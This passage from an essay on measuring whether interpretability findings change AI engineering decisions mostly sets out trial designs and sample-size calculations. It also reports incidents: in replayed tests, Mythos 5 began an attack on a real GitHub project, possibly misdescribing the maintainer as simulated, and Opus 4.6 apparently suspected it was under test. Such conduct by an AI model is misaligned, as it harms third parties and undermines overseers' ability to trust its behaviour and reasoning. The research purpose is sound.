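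This objection doesn't favour the earlier approach, however, because reconstruction accuracy was also a proxy, and it was even less closely connected to anything people wanted to do with a sparse autoencoder. Every research team judges its progress by some proxy, so the choice is whether to use one that somebody has compared with the goal.

The two-week check is harder to defend. It suits a researcher deciding between probes and prompts, but it would have ended work whose value appeared only years later. Defenders of basic science make the same complaint about the whole pragmatic programme. DeepMind's team accepts that some research, such as the design of new architectures, needs more time. It also reports that Anthropic's group works differently, investigating an odd behaviour wherever that leads and using an objective task mainly as a final check. That group produced the result on Sonnet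 4.5, so practical success evidently doesn't require proxy tasks at every stage.

### A concession and a new demand

Critics can fairly treat both announcements as partial concessions. In Nanda's view, near-complete reverse-engineering contributed nothing to the success on Sonnet 4.5, which needed only a subtraction. According to an outsider's account of the same history in Astral Codex Ten, methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Lindsey doesn't call the earlier programme a failure. But in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was still citing the number of features the company had extracted as evidence of progress, and breaking models down into such features is no longer the main focus of Lindsey's team.

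The concession covers a particular programme and some of its tools. Both teams still look inside models, so they haven't conceded that doing so is useless to engineers. If companies had found activations worthless, they would have moved these researchers to other work. Instead, Anthropic is giving them more urgent problems.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including monitoring. The company also assesses how significant new algorithms affect monitorability before using them in training. If a method based on activations contributed to one of those assessments and the company rejected an algorithm as a result, interpretability research would have changed the design of a model, which critics say it fails to do.

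The decline of written reasoning makes a working internal monitor more valuable but no easier to build, so demand for one isn't evidence of success. Henry quotes DeepMind's team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models that act over long periods in complicated environments. The 2026 incidents occurred in those settings. Reading text remains useful for now. It was enough to find all four of Anthropic's known incidents, and OpenAI says it would have caught the Hugging Face attack.

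### Self-reports and silence

The people who describe these uses usually belong to the teams that carried them out, and their careers and budgets depend on their work being useful. This is a stronger reason for doubt at step three than at step four, because outsiders can sometimes test a deployed safeguard by attacking it, but they can't watch a release committee consider two pages of findings about activations. Some independent checks are beginning. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks of wide-ranging access to transcripts from around the four incidents, and lets its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The investigators could ask which analyses changed anyone's mind.

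Selective publication may mislead readers more than exaggeration does. Suppose a team tries interpretability methods on 40 problems and they help with eight. If the team publishes six successes and two failures, readers see a success rate of 75%, when the true rate is 20%. Companies do publish some failures, as DeepMind has done, but a team has less reason to write up the many small ones in which a method took a week and revealed nothing.

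Companies keep quiet about successes as well as failures. A probe that detects attacks may work better if attackers don't know how it was trained, and a finding that improves a product may be a trade secret. Unreported successes make interpretability look less useful than it is, and no one outside the companies can tell whether this effect is larger than the opposite effect of unreported failures.

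The most common omission is a baseline. Anthropic and Google have published comparisons for their production probes, which is one reason those cases are convincing. In audits and investigations, researchers more often confirm a finding with a second method, which is valuable but does not replace a baseline. If varying the prompt confirms that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the finding is probably true, but it remains unclear whether someone who only varied prompts would have found it, or how long that would have taken.

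The AISI incident comes close to providing such a comparison, because two groups investigated the same behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on simulations, written reasoning and direct questions. Anthropic could also examine the model's internals, but one of its most widely reported results was behavioural too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models in their simulations, so the two groups differ somewhat on how unusual Mythos 5 is. Part of the reason may be that a replay places other models in the middle of a transcript that Mythos 5 wrote. More replays from different starting points could resolve that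 disagreement without examining the model's internals. Internal evidence would be useful if it showed whether Mythos 5 internally represented the maintainer as a real person while calling him simulated in its written reasoning, which replays can't show.

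## How to design a test of uptake

Companies have published several cases in which somebody consulted an interpretability finding before making a decision, but very few in which anyone checked what the decision would have been without it. A test of uptake has to estimate that counterfactual decision.

### The quantity to estimate

For a single fault, the effect of a finding is

effect = Y(with the finding) − Y(without the finding)

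*Y* is the outcome, such as 1 if the engineers identify the right cause and 0 if they don't. The retailer's engineers either saw the report on the refund feature or they didn't, so researchers can observe *Y* in only one of the two cases. They can still estimate the average effect over many faults if the faults with and without a report are otherwise alike.

The effect depends heavily on the choice of *Y*. Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action makes *Y* the decision, so the effect is zero if the engineers would have relabelled the refund reviews anyway.

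Researchers also have to choose between measuring the effect of offering a finding and the effect of reading it. The first is more useful for deciding whether to pay for more interpretability reports, and the second for learning whether findings persuade their readers. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in the control group. Since most of the invited mayors stayed away, the invitation raised that chance by only about 4 points (0.38 × 10).

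### Four rival explanations

A finding and an engineering change can have a common cause. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley point out that a breakthrough in chemistry can prompt both a new Wikipedia article and a series of follow-up papers. The papers will then resemble the article even if no chemist has read it. Similarly, if a new model has an obvious fault, interpretability researchers and engineers may both start working on it in the same month.

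Engineers may also discover the same thing independently. Nearly a third of the municipalities in the control group sent reminder letters even though their mayors had not been invited. Crediting the invitation with every letter sent by the invited group would have put its effect at 36 percentage points instead of 4.

People sometimes credit a tool or idea with help it didn't give. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 software tasks. The 16 experienced developers estimated afterwards that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Engineers may also misremember which paper inspired a design, so a test of uptake should check their recollections.

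Finally, engineers may adopt a tool without its explanation. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation to send letters, with no research behind it, might have worked as well. Likewise, an engineer who has never heard of the refund feature might find the instruction "retrain the layers after the fourteenth" useful.

### Decision logs

Medical researchers have long studied whether a test result changes what doctors do. In the most common design, doctors record a treatment plan, see the test result, and record a new plan. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) calls this a diagnostic before-after study. A US registry of PET scans for cancer used this design. The scans changed the decision whether to treat in more than a third of patients.

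The same design would work for engineers:

1. An engineer receives a fault and the ordinary evidence about it, then writes down the suspected cause and the planned change. The researchers lock this entry.
2. The engineer reads the interpretability finding.
3. The engineer writes a new plan without seeing the old one. Researchers took this precaution in *Phase IV noninferiority controlled randomized trial*, a study of a test for lactase deficiency, so that the first plan would not bias the second.
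4. The researchers record what the engineer eventually changes and whether the fault goes away.

The main outcome is the share of faults for which engineers changed their plan, broken down by finding. Staub and colleagues insist on this breakdown because without it nobody can tell whether the changes depended on the result. If engineers revise their plans as often after an uninformative report as after an informative one, they may have benefited only from reconsidering them.

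The main weakness is that the first plan is hypothetical. An engineer may write "retrain on everything" less cautiously when the plan can still change, just as a doctor may write "operate" less cautiously when a scan is coming. One remedy would be to tell the engineers in advance that, for a random tenth of the faults, they must carry out their first plan without seeing the finding. This would give them a reason to take every first plan seriously, and it would also give the researchers a small randomised comparison.

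A changed plan may also be no better than the old one. Staub and colleagues describe how MRI scans reveal additional breast tumours and lead to more extensive surgery, some of it unnecessary. A randomised trial then found that the scans didn't reduce repeat operations. In another trial, scans for low back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses without changing their treatment plans. A convincing picture of a circuit could easily make engineers more confident without changing their plans either.

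An unchanged plan doesn't prove that the finding was poor. *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies* explains why even a perfectly accurate test may change nothing. For example, the patient may already receive the best care or be unable to get the treatment. Likewise, an engineer may have already planned the right repair or may lack permission to retrain the model. Engineers should therefore record a reason in the log whenever the plan stays the same.

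### Randomised access to reports

Becker and colleagues offer a good template for a stronger test. Each developer listed real issues from a project they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. Because developers made the list first, they could not pick easier issues for one condition or split a task into smaller pieces to look more productive.

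For interpretability, the researchers would first collect faults and write down what counts as the right cause of each. They would sort the faults by type and difficulty, then randomly choose half of each group. Engineers would get an interpretability report on those faults. On the rest, they should get a report of similar length from the best ordinary method, such as tests of the model's behaviour. Without this second report, the trial would measure the value of any help at all rather than the value of interpretability in particular. Judges who don't know which report an engineer saw would then score the engineer's diagnosis. The researchers could also measure the time taken and the accuracy of the repaired model.

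All participants should learn to read the reports before being assigned to groups. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial inside a company, the researchers trained all the developers on the AI tools first, partly as an incentive to take part. In an interpretability trial, training everyone first would also separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the training.

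Planting comparable faults is hard. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied four interpretability techniques to 61 models with planted quirks. How easily the techniques could detect a quirk depended substantially on how the training data was generated, even when the quirk was equally strong in the models' behaviour. A trial that uses only one method to generate this data may therefore measure how easy that method makes faults to detect. It would be better to plant each fault using several methods and randomise within each method.

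The main weakness of randomised access is that people and tasks can drop out before randomisation. METR (2026), which ran the Becker trial, had this problem in a follow-up with newer AI tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. An interpretability trial could have the same problem, since engineers who rely on activations may refuse to work without them and managers may keep urgent faults out of the trial. The researchers should at least record every eligible fault and engineer, including those left out.

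### Matched comparison before and after

Once a finding is public, nobody can withhold it. Researchers can instead compare projects that could use the finding with similar projects that couldn't, for instance because their models have a different architecture:

effect = (after − before in exposed projects) − (after − before in matched projects)

Suppose the share of projects that retrain only the later layers rises from 10% to 25% among projects exposed to the finding, and from 10% to 18% among matched unexposed projects. About 8 points of the 15-point rise would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of exposure is 7 percentage points. The two groups should match on size, resources and earlier trends, and the people coding the data need to separate real uses of the finding from mentions. The main weakness is that the estimate would also include the effect of anything else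 that reached only the exposed projects, such as a new software library for their architecture.

Thompson and Hanley removed that weakness by randomising. They had doctoral students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, uploaded a random half in January 2015, and held back the rest. They then compared each article's wording with that of journal papers from before and after the upload. Uploading an article changed about one in 830 of the meaningful words in related papers.

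They also estimated the effect without randomisation, using ordinary new Wikipedia articles, and got a similar figure of 0.14 percentage points. But about half of that came from a correction for natural drift in scientific language, which they had to simulate because they had no control group. The two sets of articles also differed, so the agreement is weaker support for non-random methods than it looks.

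Interpretability researchers could use the randomised version without withholding any findings. They could write a two-page guide for engineers to each of 80 published findings, then send out 40 of the guides, chosen at random. This would measure the effect of publicity, which is smaller than the whole effect of a finding because engineers may already know some of the findings. The researchers should check early on that people are reading the guides. When Thompson and Hanley repeated their experiment with 45 econometrics articles, the articles got so few views that the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

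### A plausible but wrong finding

None of these designs shows whether the content of a finding matters. To test that, researchers can replace the finding with a false one of the same form and see whether the method built on it still works. The retailer's method retrains only the layers after the fourteenth. The researchers would run it again on other sets of layers with the same number of weights, tune each version equally, and compare how many refund reviews the models still mislabel. If randomly chosen layers do just as well, the method may be good, but the finding contributes nothing to it. Tests of this kind in model editing showed that tracing a fact to a layer hardly helped anyone choose which layer to edit.

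Such a test also needs a positive control, a case in which the true finding certainly matters. Otherwise a tie might only mean the test can't detect a difference. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends positive controls after a research programme in which several apparent findings disappeared once someone checked the instruments.

With engineers as participants, the comparison needs three groups. The percentages below are invented and show how often each group might identify the right cause:

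| True report | Wrong report | No report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | Engineers used the content and could tell when it was wrong |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | Any report made them look harder, and the content didn't matter |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | They used the content but trusted it too much |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | They ignored the reports or couldn't use them |

The main weakness is that a wrong finding is hard to construct. Engineers will dismiss an absurd finding, and a partly right one will make the true finding look less useful than it is. Wrong reports can also damage a product, so the researchers should use copies of models and warn participants that some reports are wrong. That warning will probably make engineers more suspicious of the true reports than they would be at work.

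### An illustrative trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether interpretability reports help its engineers identify the causes of faults. With ordinary reports they are right 30% of the time, and the company would consider a rise to 50% worthwhile. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the trial's power), and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of faults needed in each group is

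n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.50 and p̄ is their average, 0.40. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

n = (1.96·√0.48 + 0.84·√0.46)² / 0.20² ≈ 93

So the company needs about 93 faults per group, or 186 in all. Suppose the engineers then identify 28 causes with ordinary reports and 47 with interpretability reports. The difference is about 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 34, so even a successful trial of this size leaves a lot of doubt about how useful the reports are.

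The formula assumes that every fault is independent. If the company assigns whole teams to one kind of report, it isn't, because a good team will do well on all its faults. The required number grows to

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of faults per team and ρ measures how alike the results within a team are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different teams) to 1 (identical). With ten faults per team:

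| ρ | Faults per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 135 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 177 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 261 | 27 |

Giving each team more faults is a poor substitute for recruiting more teams. At a ρ of 0.10, nine teams per group cannot provide as much information as 93 independent faults, no matter how many faults each team works through.

The company could instead randomise faults within each team, as Becker and colleagues did within each developer's list. Differences between teams would then affect both groups equally. But an engineer who reads about the refund feature on Monday may recognise a similar fault on Tuesday, when no interpretability report is available. If this raises the control group's success rate from 30% to 35%, the company needs 170 faults per group, almost as many as if it assigned whole teams with a ρ of 0.10. Randomising within teams therefore makes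 sense mainly when the faults have little in common.

Unread reports increase the required sample size even more. If only 38% of the engineers open theirs, the same share as the mayors who came to the session, the expected success rate falls from 50% to about 38%, and the company needs roughly 600 faults per group.

After identifying a fault's cause, engineers still have to repair it. They might repair 60% of faults with ordinary reports and 65% with interpretability reports, because retraining on corrected examples often works without a diagnosis. Detecting that difference would take almost 1,500 faults per group. A trial with 93 per group could show that interpretability reports greatly improve diagnosis, but it would have little chance of detecting such a small improvement in repairs.

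### How long to wait

Thompson and Hanley looked at papers published three to nine months after they uploaded their articles. They found effects on the papers' introductions, results and conclusions, but no significant effect on the methods sections. This period may have been too short to detect a change in practice, because chemists often plan their experiments more than nine months before publication, as Thompson and Hanley note. The estimate for methods was also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on introductions.

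Waiting longer creates a different problem, because the control group may discover the finding independently. If a finding brings a change forward by a year, a check after six months will show a large effect and a check after three years will show none. Researchers should record the date of each change and compare how long the groups took, rather than check only once whether it has happened. They should also decide in advance how long to follow the groups, based on how long engineers take to train and release a model. A new prompt may need only weeks of follow-up, while a new architecture may need two years or more.

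### Recording failures and non-adoption

A study that starts from adopted findings can't show what made engineers adopt them. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) avoided this problem by following up all 73 trials that a team of behavioural scientists had run with 30 US cities. In each trial, a city tested a new version of a letter or email, for example to get more people to pay their bills. The cities kept using the new version after 20 of the trials (27%).

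The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the versions that had seemed to do worse than the control, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30% of those with a significant positive one. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending a similar letter before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new version 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the letter was new. Researchers and behavioural scientists had predicted a gap of only 11 points.

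DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, and AI companies may well behave similarly. Engineers can act on a finding about mislabelled data during a retraining process that already runs every month, whereas steering may require them to change the software that serves the model. A low adoption rate would then reflect the company's routines as much as the quality of the finding. Trials should record whether each proposed change fits an existing process, and compare findings within each group.

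Researchers should start keeping records when a finding appears, before anyone knows whether it will be used. For each finding, they would note whether engineers read it, tried it, abandoned it after a failure, put it into the system or later removed it. They should record failed attempts separately because these take up engineers' time. A finding that helps engineers with ten faults but misleads them on thirty may do more harm than good, even though a list of successes would show ten clear cases of uptake.

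### AI agents as the engineers

AI agents could make these trials much cheaper. Researchers can run agents thousands of times, as in *AuditBench*, and reset them between faults so that nothing from an earlier report carries over.

Using agents would also remove the main weakness of decision logs. The researchers can copy an agent's working state just before it would see the finding, then give the finding to one copy and an ordinary report to the other. Both carry out their plans on copies of the model, so neither plan is hypothetical. This comes close to observing what happens to a single fault with and without the finding, but agents vary from run to run, so each condition needs several runs. Testing wrong findings on agents also raises fewer ethical problems, because no human engineer wastes a week on them.

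However, the trial needs a variety of faults as well as repeated runs. A thousand runs on ten faults give precise results for those ten but leave the results for other faults uncertain. The control group may also be contaminated if the agent learned a published finding in training, so the trial should use findings published after that training or faults that nobody has written about.

Such a trial would measure whether a finding helps a particular agent, with particular instructions and tools, to repair a model. Where agents do the debugging, this would directly measure engineering practice. It wouldn't show whether people would look for the finding, trust it or get permission to act on it, the steps where most of the mayors and cities stopped. Researchers could make the trial more realistic by leaving the report in a folder among other documents, instead of including it in the agent's instructions,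 and recording whether the agent opens it. They could also give a sample of the same faults to human engineers to find out whether the reports that help agents also help people.
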